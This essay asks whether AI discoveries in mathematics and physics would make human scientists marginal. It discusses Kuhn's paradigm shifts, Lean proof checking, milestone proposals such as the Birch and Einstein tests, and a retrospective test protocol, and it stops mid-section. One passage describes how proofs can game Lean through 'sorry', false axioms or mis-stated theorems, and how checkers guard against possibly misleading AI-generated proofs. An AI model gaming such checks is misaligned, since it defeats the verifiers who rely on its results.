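# AI discoveries in mathematics and physics as a test of whether human scientists still matter

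## What is the milestone, and what is it supposed to show?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in research in mathematics and theoretical physics, and several scientists and heads of AI companies have named the kind of discovery that would, in their view, mean machines had outdone human researchers. Some name a physical theory on the scale of Einstein's relativity, and others the proof of a conjecture that has defeated mathematicians for generations. They all infer that once an AI makes a discovery that changes how mathematicians or physicists think, human contribution to science will be marginal.

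The event and the inference require different evidence. Specialists can establish the event by examining one discovery and what their field did with it. The inference concerns all later research, most of it far less spectacular, and requires comparing a world with human researchers to one without them. A person could therefore accept that the event has happened and still reject the inference. Human researchers might also become marginal without any great discovery, if AI systems gradually take over the ordinary work. Whether a result is correct, whether it changes how a field thinks, and how much humans contributed to it are separate questions, and evidence on one does little to answer the others.

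### A ladder of discoveries

Discoveries that people call great differ in what they add to their field's tools and questions, and three ranked levels are enough to sort them.

The lowest rung is settling an open problem with existing tools. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. According to *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), the model produced a family of counterexamples with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

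At the next level, the solver has to invent the method. For some two thousand years after the Greeks, Western mathematics was geometry. In 1637 René Descartes published a way to translate curves into equations. A circle of radius r becomes x² + y² = r², and finding where two curves cross becomes solving two equations together. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) recounts how mathematicians came to use algebra for problems that geometers could not solve with their own methods.

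At the top, a new theory changes which questions scientists ask. Einstein arrived at special relativity in 1905 after noticing that classical mechanics and Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism contradicted each other in their treatment of light. His theory gave physicists reason to stop asking how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the medium in which they had supposed that light travelled.

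A discovery can move up this ladder after its author has finished with it. Mathematicians first used Descartes's algebra as a tool, then studied it for its own sake, and that study led to calculus and eventually to set theory, the foundation of modern mathematics. No one in 1637 could have known which rung the work would reach. A problem's fame and difficulty are also poor guides to the rung its solution belongs on. A conjecture may stay open for a century and then be settled by a clever combination of known methods, which would be a magnificent result on the lowest rung. So people who name "a new relativity" as the milestone may have a quite different achievement in mind from people who name "a famous conjecture".

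The ladder runs from problem solving at the bottom to theory building at the top. Problem solving settles a question that someone has already stated, while theory building creates the concepts that explain why the answer holds and show which questions to ask next. The physicist Richard Feynman's path integral, which describes a quantum system by combining all the ways something could happen, is an extreme example of theory building. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that nobody has fully defined it in strict mathematical terms, yet it shaped modern physics and gave mathematicians new ways to tell knots apart and to count shapes in complicated geometries.

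Burtsev and colleagues divide research into setting the agenda, formalising ideas, proposing conjectures, and solving and verifying. They found AI well advanced at checking proofs and making progress at solving problems, but weak at choosing questions. In June 2026 they wrote that no AI system had yet invented a radically new concept or paradigm. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Quanta Magazine that most of his own work is putting known facts together in standard ways, and that he only occasionally makes an analogy or a new definition. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University found it hard to imagine anyone but humans guiding the programme of mathematics. These remarks are compatible, because creative work may matter most even if it takes up very few of a mathematician's working hours.

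### Paradigm shifts, and whether mathematics has them

The usual vocabulary for the top of the ladder comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that scientists in a mature field spend most of their time on what he called normal science, research that solves problems within accepted concepts and methods. He called the accepted framework a paradigm. It includes theories, instruments, standards and, above all, model solutions that students learn from and later researchers imitate. Researchers get their puzzles from the paradigm, along with ways to attack them and a standard for judging the answers. Kuhn compared this work to solving a crossword or a chess problem, because the solver can reasonably expect to succeed and already knows roughly what would count as a solution.

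Kuhn used the word "anomaly" for a troublesome puzzle that scientists can't solve. His contemporary Karl Popper thought one reproducible anomaly should be enough to refute a theory, but Kuhn observed that scientists mostly ignore anomalies or explain them away, and he thought normal science needed that stubbornness. A crisis begins only when anomalies accumulate, or undermine something everyone relies on, such as a common instrument, and researchers lose confidence that the paradigm can resolve them. If they then adopt a rival framework, the change is what Kuhn called a scientific revolution or paradigm shift.

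The new framework has to resolve the worst anomalies and keep most of the old one's power to solve problems, though it may lose some of the old explanations. Words it keeps from the old framework can also change meaning. Kuhn's example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, was "mass", which is always conserved in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's.

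By this standard, many admirable results are normal science, including the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Jeannot thinks AI may only accelerate normal science, and he fears a flood of incremental results in which real shifts become rarer. Kuhn's account also makes the milestone harder to date than its proponents tend to assume, because a paradigm shift is something a community does. An AI could write down a new theory of gravity in an afternoon, but the shift would come when physicists adopted it, and Kuhn held that no rule of logic compels them to do so at any given moment.

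Kuhn drew his cases from the natural sciences, and historians have argued for half a century over whether his account of revolutions fits mathematics. Michael Crowe opened the dispute in 1975 by declaring it a law that revolutions never occur in mathematics. He held that in a revolution something, whether a king or a theory, "must be overthrown and irrevocably discarded". Physicists discarded the ether, but nobody has discarded Euclid's theorems. Joseph Dauben answered that mathematics does have revolutions, and he likened them to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced the king but kept the monarchy. He argued that the old order in mathematics also persists, under different terms and in a wider setting. Andrew Aberdein, in *Redefining Revolutions* (2018), remarks that this puts Dauben much closer to Crowe than one might expect.

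Others took positions in between. Mehrtens (1976), in *T. S. Kuhn's theories and mathematics*, rejected applying "revolution" and "crisis" to mathematics but kept Kuhn's ideas about how scientific communities work. Crowe's own views changed, and his *Ten Misconceptions about Mathematics and Its History* lists claims he had once accepted but had come to think seriously wrong. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (Aberdein, 2022) reports that one belief Crowe came to call a misconception was that mathematics is cumulative. Crowe eventually called the question of revolutions largely one of definition.

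That seems right, but we can still test for a counterpart to a paradigm shift in mathematics. It would be a change in the objects that mathematicians define, the questions they pursue or the arguments they accept, while the old theorems stay true. The move from geometry to algebra was such a change, and Isaac Newton opposed it. He found algebraic methods "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea" and believed that people who manipulated symbols did not understand what they were doing. Four centuries after Descartes, hardly any mathematician would say that mathematical truth rests on geometry. If an AI's proof changed mathematics that much, it could count as a comparable shift even if it overthrew no theorem.

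### Two senses of "marginal"

In everyday speech a marginal contribution is a small share of the work. If an AI writes a thousand pages of a proof and a mathematician writes two, the human share by page count is about 0.2 per cent. The other sense concerns what would go missing if the humans withdrew:

human contribution = V(humans and AI) − V(AI alone)

Here V stands for the value of the research that gets done. The two senses can differ in either direction. Suppose the mathematician used the two pages to choose the problem and point to the one promising approach, and the AI on its own would have used its computing time on questions nobody cares about. The mathematician's share of the work is tiny, but the loss without it would be large. If a team instead does half the work on a proof that the AI would have finished alone a week later, the team's share is large, but withdrawing it would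 only delay the proof by a week.

A great AI discovery shows that human scientists no longer matter only if research would lose little without them. Suppose humans and AI together produce research worth 100, while AI alone would produce 20 and humans alone 10. Research would then lose 90 without the AI and 80 without the humans. These losses add up to more than 100 because each side makes the other more productive. A discovery that no human could have made without AI is evidence about the first loss, but not the second. Estimating the second requires knowing what the AI would have achieved unaided, which takes evidence about how much of the work was still human.

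The answer also depends on what V counts. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a 2026 statement by a group of researchers on the values of their field, says that proofs confer the highest degree of certainty and also impart understanding. If V counts true theorems, an AI working alone could in principle score very high. If V counts human understanding, V(AI alone) is zero because no humans are involved, and humans could never become marginal by definition. Neither extreme is an interesting test. A more useful V would count correct answers to questions worth asking, which again requires judging which questions are worth asking.

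Because V covers research as a whole, a loss of ground in one area may not show up in the total. Optimisation, or finding the best value of a function, was once a central concern of pure mathematics. In the middle of the twentieth century, computer methods turned much of that work into calculation, and the focus moved from proofs to applications. Adam Topaz of the University of Alberta expects a similar shift, with AI proving many things and mathematicians moving to a higher level of abstraction. This is a reasonable reading of the past, but the history of optimisation doesn't guarantee that there will always be a higher level that machines haven't reached.

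### How mathematicians and physicists decide that a result is right

A proof starts from axioms, statements that mathematicians agree to assume, and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from what came before. Long proofs combine many smaller results, called lemmas. Traditionally, other specialists read the proof and look for gaps, which works as long as there are enough competent readers. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, asked specialists in computer verification to check one of his proofs. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, he did so because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for his reasoning. Half a year later, they confirmed that the proof was correct.

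Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, has become a common tool for such checks. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as code. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Like other software, Lean has had bugs. To guard against these, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in two of them, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Unlike a language model, which works by statistics, the kernel applies fixed rules exactly.

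A user can cheat in Lean, or fool themselves, by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof or by declaring a new axiom, possibly a false one. Lean can print a list of every axiom on which a theorem depends, and for an honest proof the list contains at most three. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another allows an element to be chosen from any non-empty collection, and the third treats related objects as the same object. There is a stricter procedure for code that might be deliberately misleading, and the Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Someone writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through one or more independent checkers, and checks that it proves the theorem in the trusted file.

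The one thing left for people to judge is whether the formal statement means what its author says it means. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which assigns a value ζ(s) to each complex number s other than 1, and it governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Under the hypothesis, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. If someone mistakenly added the condition that the real part of s is greater than 1, the statement would be true only because the zeta function has no zeros there, and Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it. The author could still name the result "TheRiemannHypothesis". *Did you prove it?*, from the Lean community, describes this trap in the same terms.

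People guard against this by reading the formal statements. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contains formal versions of several famous theorems and conjectures, and its maintainers have compared them with the ordinary versions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to the library. When Mathlib has no statement to compare with, a Lean expert has to read the new one and confirm that it means what the author claims. Lean cannot check whether a theorem is deep or dull, or whether it explains anything.

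Physics has no equivalent of the kernel that checks proofs in a proof assistant. Physicists test a theory against measurements and against its rivals, and a theory that passes may still fail a later test. Kuhn named five qualities scientists use to compare theories: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), scope beyond the data it was meant to explain, simplicity, and fruitfulness for further research. He did not think these settle the choice, since scientists can disagree about whether a theory is simple and about how much simplicity should weigh against accuracy.

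The standards for judging a physical theory may also change. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought his theory of gravity a poor one because it gave no mechanism by which bodies could act on each other across empty space, whereas Descartes had at least proposed vortices. By the time Charles-Augustin de Coulomb proposed his law of electric attraction, Newton's theory had become the model of a good theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the similarity of Coulomb's equation to Newton's counted in its favour. A computer can settle whether an AI's proof is correct long before anyone knows whether the proof matters, but a new physical theory from an AI has to persuade people whose idea of a good theory it may change.

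The question became practical in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified both the statement and the proof.

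## Who proposed the milestone, and why this threshold?

Forecasts of a result like Alpöge's are almost as old as AI research. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In the same list, which the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints, they also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion and write music that critics would admire. They had some reason for optimism, because in 1956 they and Cliff Shaw had devised the Logic Theory Machine, which proved a number of early theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to build mathematics up from logic. The chess prediction came true in 1997, about thirty years late.

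The theorem took longer, partly because "discover and prove" are two achievements. When the computer scientist Simon Colton returned to the forecast in the 2000s, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, he found that computers had made important conjectures and had proved well-known results, but none had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. Colton also tried to clarify what counts as important. Anyone can define a new kind of number, but mathematicians are unlikely to call it a discovery if it has no interesting properties and no bearing on earlier results. And a theorem may matter less than what its author invented to prove it. Évariste Galois introduced groups to show that some polynomial equations have no solution by the usual formulas, and the groups turned out to matter more than the result. On a strict reading, the AI disproof of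 Erdős's conjecture in 2026 met only half of the 1958 forecast, since Erdős had supplied the question.

The Fredkin Foundation, which already offered a prize for a world-champion chess program, announced another for mathematical discovery by computer. Amarel (1984) reports in *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery* that a committee of mathematicians and computer scientists led by Woody Bledsoe was to write the rules, and that Bledsoe hoped the prize would "stimulate the use of computers in mathematical research".

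The most demanding of the foundation's awards was the Leibniz Prize, for the proof of a "substantial" theorem in which a computer had played a major role. The American Mathematical Society's page *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* gives the criteria. The paper had to be a plausible candidate for one of the society's established prizes or even a Fields Medal. The proof had to be at least as sophisticated as the great classical theorems were when they first appeared, and the computer had to do more than auxiliary work. The computer's work could qualify by contributing new techniques, original definitions, interesting intermediate results or a prospect of wider application. The society lists winners of the two lesser prizes but none of the Leibniz Prize, and it plans no more awards because the money has run out. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture, some forty years after the prize was announced,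 would have been an obvious candidate if the prize had still been awarded.

The Leibniz Prize left room for a human partner, but others asked when computers would no longer need one. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, discussed the prospect of computers overtaking mathematicians in an essay in 2000. In a later talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (Gowers, 2017), he expected computers to surpass people at finding proofs "within a small number of decades". He wanted to work out how mathematicians avoid trying every possible chain of steps, in enough detail to teach their methods to a computer. His forecast about finding proofs leaves open who would decide what to prove.

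Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, issued the challenge in 2016, according to Scientific American, and set it out fully in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021). The goal is to develop AI systems by 2050 that carry out research on their own and make major discoveries, including some worthy of a Nobel Prize. They would have to choose their topics strategically and explain in publications why the work matters. The prize itself is a symbol, and Kitano would count the challenge as practically met once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was a person. An AI could publish under an invented identity, much like Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, whom nobody is known to have met.

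Kitano's method is more provocative than his goal. Scientists normally look for the hypothesis most likely to matter, but Kitano would have machines generate and test as many hypotheses as possible without judging their value in advance. He expects some of them to turn out to be major. He answers the objection that science depends on asking the right question by pointing to chess, where early AI researchers made a similar argument. He says they thought brute force was hopeless and human rules of thumb were essential, but massive computing and machine learning won.

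The analogy is weaker than it looks, for reasons Kitano gives. A game has a finite number of positions, and a program can describe each one exactly. In science, the number of possible hypotheses has no known limit, descriptions of nature are often inaccurate, and testing an idea may take a slow and expensive experiment. Kitano would therefore start with molecular biology, which is sensible but far from relativity, because many of its hypotheses have the same form and robots could test them in bulk.

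### From answering questions to asking them

The more recent proposals mostly support the objection. In autumn 2023, a group of mathematicians and physicists at a research programme in Cambridge watched a recorded lecture by Bryan Birch. In the early 1960s, Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had used a Cambridge computer to plot data about elliptic curves, which are given by a type of cubic equation. The plots led them to a conjecture that is still open and is one of the most famous in mathematics. Yang-Hui He (2026) recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that the group half-jokingly proposed naming a test for AI after Birch.

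A discovery passes the Birch test if it is automatic, interpretable and non-trivial. "Automatic" means that the AI produced it without human intervention. *Mathematics* (2025), a later essay by Yang-Hui He, sets a stricter standard that rules out human choice even of the data, the literature and the algorithm. "Interpretable" means that a mathematician can state the discovery precisely as a conjecture, and "non-trivial" means that it is hard and interesting enough for experts to work on.

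In *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024), Yang-Hui He discusses several results that came close to meeting the criteria. Neural networks learned to predict certain properties of geometric shapes with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy, but nobody could extract a formula from them, so the work was not interpretable. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used AI to find a new relation among knot invariants, the quantities that help mathematicians tell knots apart. The result failed the non-triviality criterion because the researchers proved the relation themselves, leaving other experts with nothing to work on.

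A pattern that Yang-Hui He and three colleagues found in elliptic curves came closest to the milestone, but it fell short because humans had intervened. An AI was surprisingly good at sorting the curves by rank, a measure of how plentiful their rational solutions are. The researchers looked inside it to find out why, and discovered an oscillation that resembles a flock of starlings when plotted. Number theorists are still working on these "murmurations".

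Under the non-triviality criterion, a conjecture can fail because someone proves it too quickly. As AI systems get better at proving things, a conjecture will also have to be hard for them to prove to keep a community of experts busy, so one that would have passed in 2023 might fail a few years later even if it is just as original.

Yang-Hui He wrote in November 2026 that no major conjecture raised by AI had yet passed the test. In the same paper he described five AI results from that summer, including the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, as automatic, interpretable and hardly trivial. The two statements are compatible if the test concerns raising conjectures, because the AI systems had settled questions that people had raised. "Automatic" also overstates how independently the systems worked, since by his own account all five results began with mathematicians who cared about the question.

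Deciding what is non-trivial also takes people. Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, notes that programs now generate conjectures at scale while humans still have to judge whether they are worth anything, and proposes a numerical score. A model turns each conjecture into a list of numbers, x, and the score is its distance from a cluster of known conjectures:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

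Here μ is the centre of the cluster and Σ describes how widely it spreads in each direction. A gap of a given size counts for more in a direction where the known conjectures barely vary. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, can show where a new statement lies in relation to old ones, but not whether number theorists would want to spend a year on it, which is the point of the criterion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests a more direct approach, tracking how much mathematicians later use a concept that an AI discovered. That would measure the right thing, but it would take a long time to produce a result.

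Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in March 2025 that asking questions matters more than answering them. He was responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf describes himself as a straight-A student who was shocked to find, once he began a PhD, that he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict what examiners would ask but struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks people usually make the mistake of picturing Einstein as a scaled-up good student. Copernicus had to propose that the Earth circles the Sun, contrary to nearly everything he had read. Wolf doubts that anyone is training AI systems to do that, and he expected them to be "yes-men on servers" instead.

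Wolf also said in advance what would not change his mind. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo astonished experts in the board game Go with move 37 of a game against the champion Lee Sedol, but Wolf considered the move a straight-A answer to a problem defined by the rules. He expected AI to soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and he wouldn't count that either. He thought the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent Go, or in mathematics to connect unrelated fields and open a new one. To test for this ability, he suggested taking a recent discovery that a model couldn't know about and seeing whether the model starts to ask the right questions.

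Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company behind move 37, had drawn the same distinction two months earlier, in a January 2025 interview. He said that AI systems could play Go at world-champion level, but asked whether one could have invented the game, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. He thought AI still needed to be able to form new hypotheses or conjectures, not just prove existing ones. A year later, heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports, he repeated that solving an equation or a conjecture would not be enough.

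At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis turned the remark about relativity into a test. He proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. People now call this the Einstein test, and researchers have begun to attempt versions of it.

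Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested the discovery of a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. Physicists have no confirmed theory that does this. On 24 September 2025, Altman was on stage at the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin when his host connected him by video to David Deutsch, a physicist in Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*.

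Headlines reported Altman's question to Deutsch as a declaration that his company's future model GPT-8 would be AGI if it solved quantum gravity. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him imagining that GPT-8 had solved the problem and could "tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had chosen to work on it. He asked whether this would convince Deutsch even if it still looked like the output of a language model. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

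The AI's account of why it pursued the problem matters more to Deutsch than the headlines suggest. He doesn't believe anyone can test for AGI the way they test software. In remarks reported by The Decoder, he says that we recognise people as general intelligences by their histories, and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. Science, for him, means seeing a problem, guessing at explanations and then criticising and testing them. So it isn't clear that he would also have said yes to a theory of quantum gravity without that account.

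| Proposal | What the AI must do | Who judges | What a pass would show, according to its proposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year forecast (1958) | Discover and prove an important new theorem | Nobody named; in practice, mathematicians | AI research has kept up its early pace |
| Leibniz Prize (1980s) | Play a major role in proving a theorem of prize-winning quality | A committee that the American Mathematical Society appointed | A computer has made a substantial contribution to mathematics |
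| Proof-finding forecast (2017) | Find proofs better than people do | Nobody named | Computers have overtaken people at this one task |
| Nobel Turing Challenge (2016) | Choose topics, work autonomously and make a stream of major discoveries | The Nobel committee, symbolically | The AI is nearly comparable to a top scientist |
| Birch test (2023) | Raise an interpretable, non-trivial conjecture without human help | Experts, by choosing to work on it | AI can make genuine theoretical discoveries |
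| "Einstein AI model" (2025) | Ask questions that go against what it has learned | Left open | AI can produce scientific revolutions |
| Quantum gravity (2025) | Solve the problem and explain why and how it did so | Nobody named; in practice, physicists | AGI |
| Einstein test (2026) | Derive general relativity from knowledge up to 1911 | Anyone who can compare the result with Einstein's theory | AGI |

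The demand for new concepts is older than the AI results that made it look as if the proposers were raising the bar each time machines got near it. Yang-Hui He quotes an old adage that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, but the Leibniz Prize criteria already mentioned original definitions in the 1980s, and Wolf ruled out elegant proofs before the major AI proofs of 2026.

The last column of the table doesn't include the conclusion that human scientists would be marginal. Kitano says explicitly that his challenge doesn't imply that AI would make all major discoveries. People who do conclude that scientists would be marginal usually argue from AGI. If an AI had every human cognitive ability, it could presumably do any scientist's thinking, so anyone who accepts one discovery as proof of AGI has already accepted most of the argument. Some people fear the same milestone as a sign of danger,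 and they also assume that an AI that reached it would have abilities well beyond those the discovery required.

### Why set the bar here?

A new discovery is a good test of AI partly because it has no answer key to memorise. Most tests use questions whose answers are already known, and those answers may end up in the training data. Tests also become less useful as AI systems solve more of the problems. The organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of problems initially at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, in December 2024, when AI systems could solve about 2 per cent of them. Epoch AI then added a harder tier, with problems suited to professional mathematicians. Yang-Hui He, who helped to write that tier, reports that scores on it rose from roughly zero in April 2025 to about 90 per cent in the summer of 2026. A proof that nobody has found can't be in the training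 data, though useful pieces of it can. The Einstein test lacks this advantage because any modern physics textbook contains the answer, so Hassabis needs the training data to stop at 1911.

The other practical attraction is that results can be checked, at least in mathematics. When a company announces a proof, outsiders can run it through Lean instead of taking the company's word for it. Yang-Hui He thinks AI companies took up mathematics because they want to sell systems whose output customers can verify, and mathematics is the clearest demonstration. Checking also helps companies build these systems. In a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program such as Lean scores each of the model's attempts, and training favours those that scored well.

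AI companies can train most effectively for the problems that are easiest to check, so success on them probably overstates what AI can do where nobody can write a scoring program. Requiring checkable answers also shifts the milestone towards problem solving and away from higher-level work, since no program can tell whether a new conjecture will prove fruitful or whether a theory of quantum gravity is right.

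Great discoveries appeal as a threshold largely because they are rare. If an AI proves a conjecture that generations of mathematicians have failed to prove, its work can be compared directly with theirs, and nobody can dismiss the result as routine. Wolf estimates that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year and agrees with Amodei that they account for most of a century's progress, while the rest is "mostly noise". If that were true, an AI that could reliably produce paradigm shifts would take over most of what matters in science, even if people went on doing everything else.

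I don't think Wolf's own example supports calling the rest noise. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won a Nobel Prize for turning it into a gene-editing tool. By Wolf's account, their insight came 25 years after other biologists discovered CRISPR. They could not have reinterpreted it without that earlier work.

Finally, the proposers mostly choose mathematics and theoretical physics because the work depends more on thought than on laboratories. At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, an annual meeting of prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists with young researchers, panellists were much more willing to imagine AI automating mathematics than physics. In *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left*, Musser explains that the main bottleneck in physics is the cost of experiments. The particle physicist Kyle Cranmer spoke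 of experiments that take ten or twenty years to plan and carry out, and even a brilliant AI would have to wait for the results.

Choosing theory therefore isolates the ability people want to measure. If an AI fails to prove a conjecture, the cause can't be a shortage of telescope time. But the milestone covers an unusual part of science. Most researchers spend their days working to get data, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be poor evidence about whether an AI could replace them.

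### Is it too high, or too lucky?

Elon Musk objected to the Einstein test soon after Hassabis proposed it. He argued that Einstein was the great exception among humans, so an AI that matched him would far exceed general human intelligence. The Greek site NewsNowGR reports that Musk thinks the test defines superintelligence rather than AGI.

Hassabis told his interviewer that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, which include Einstein's. "And I mean all", heise online quotes him as saying. Musk means something closer to an ordinary person. Each is right by his own definition, and no experiment could show which definition is better.

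Musk's point is a stronger objection to another use of the test, which is judging whether human scientists still matter. Nearly every physicist alive would fail it, yet no university considers its physics department useless. An AI could also fail while matching every working physicist short of the next Einstein and putting most of them out of a job. So we would learn almost nothing from a failure about whether human scientists still matter. A pass would be impressive, but it would compare the AI with Einstein, who died in 1955. We need to know how the AI compares with the people now doing research and what they add to its work.

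Another complaint is that a single discovery doesn't show how often an AI succeeds. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a famous problem each time it tries, and a company lets it try 10,000 times. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. If one attempt succeeded, the company could announce a historic discovery even though the system fails 99.99 per cent of the time.

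A low success rate may not matter much in mathematics. If the proof checker Lean can easily reject the 9,999 failures, the one good proof is as valuable as if the AI had found it on the first attempt. Humans also nearly always fail at famous problems. But no comparable tool exists for theories of quantum gravity, and physicists would need a very long time to assess 10,000 of them. The lower the success rate, the more a discovery depends on the humans who, for now, have to identify the successful attempt.

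The better reply is to measure the rate. Kitano insists that one discovery isn't enough and that an AI scientist has to produce a continuous flow of them. Epoch AI has begun to collect suitable evidence. It asks mathematicians and physicists for open problems, and proposers and referees grade their importance in advance. Yang-Hui He reports that 10 of the 49 problems had been solved by autumn 2026, including one of the three in the top grade, "breakthrough". AI alone solved five of the ten, and humans working with AI solved the other five. These are small numbers, and experts can misjudge how important an unsolved problem is. Still, a result of 5 out of 49 for AI alone is more informative than one famous proof with no record of the failures.

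Luck is harder to deal with. Hideki Shirakawa shared a Nobel Prize for plastics that conduct electricity, work that began when an intern in his laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of a chemical and produced a thin film. Shirakawa noticed the film, worked out how to make it reliably, and then, with two colleagues, found the conditions under which it would conduct. An AI that did the same after a similar accident would arguably have been more than lucky. Kitano treats the accident as a random step that took the search outside its normal range, which a machine can do on purpose. Researchers can also check for luck in a way they can't with Einstein and relativity, by running the same AI many times from the same starting point and counting how often it makes the discovery.

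Timing is another problem, because some discoveries are out of reach until other people have developed the tools. In the 1790s the teenage Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of primes and noticed that the number of primes up to x is roughly x divided by its natural logarithm. Mathematicians proved this only in 1896, using complex analysis, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Bernhard Riemann had developed in the meantime. Gauss would therefore have failed a test of mathematical genius that required a proof of this theorem in 1800.

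The Einstein test largely avoids this, since we know that a person reached general relativity by 1915. If an AI with the same knowledge can't, the fault probably lies with the AI. We have no such assurance for quantum gravity, which may require a measurement or mathematics that doesn't exist yet. In that case, GPT-8 could fail for the same reason every physicist has.

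## Can an AI rediscover relativity from the knowledge of its time?

Hassabis described his test in a sentence or two. Anyone running it must decide what the AI may read, what question to ask it, how much help to allow and how to recognise success. In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a protocol that covers these points for a retrospective test, in which an AI must rediscover something people have already found.

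The developers first submit the design of their system and its training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, so they can't tune the system to it. The committee assembles all the knowledge available up to that breakthrough and removes anything later. The system may learn only from this material, so each new challenge requires training a model from scratch.

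Next, the testers point the AI to the problems that scientists of the time faced, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. During the test, experts act as its research assistants. When the AI asks for the result of an experiment, they supply it if people of the period had it or could have obtained it with their techniques. Otherwise, the AI may design its own approach, and the experts must carry it out.

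The run ends when the AI claims success, rightly or wrongly, or gives up. The AI passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better. An AI that does well could go on to a prospective test, in which it gets all of today's knowledge and has to find something new. Benrimoh and colleagues leave open how long a run may last and how many breakthroughs an AI must reproduce to pass overall.

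Einstein would have failed this test, because the stopping rule would have ended his run in 1913, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published equations for gravity that he defended for two years and then abandoned. But the research assistants could give an AI more help than Einstein had. General relativity predicts that starlight passing near the Sun bends by twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers first confirmed this at an eclipse in 1919. Astronomers already had the cameras to try it in 1911, so an AI could ask for the measurement and get a decisive clue that Einstein lacked.

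### What Einstein had to work with

In 1905 the main puzzle was light. Physicists supposed that it moved through the ether at a fixed speed c, so an observer moving through the ether should find that light travels at different speeds in different directions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the two halves back and forth along perpendicular paths of length L, and recombined them. If the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v, the two round trips should take these times:

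along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The Earth orbits the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the times should differ by about one part in 200 million. Michelson and Morley could have detected that, but they found no such difference. Most physicists continued to believe in the ether anyway. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes the best-known attempt to reconcile the ether with this result, Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that objects shorten along their direction of motion through the ether. If the first path shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two times become equal.

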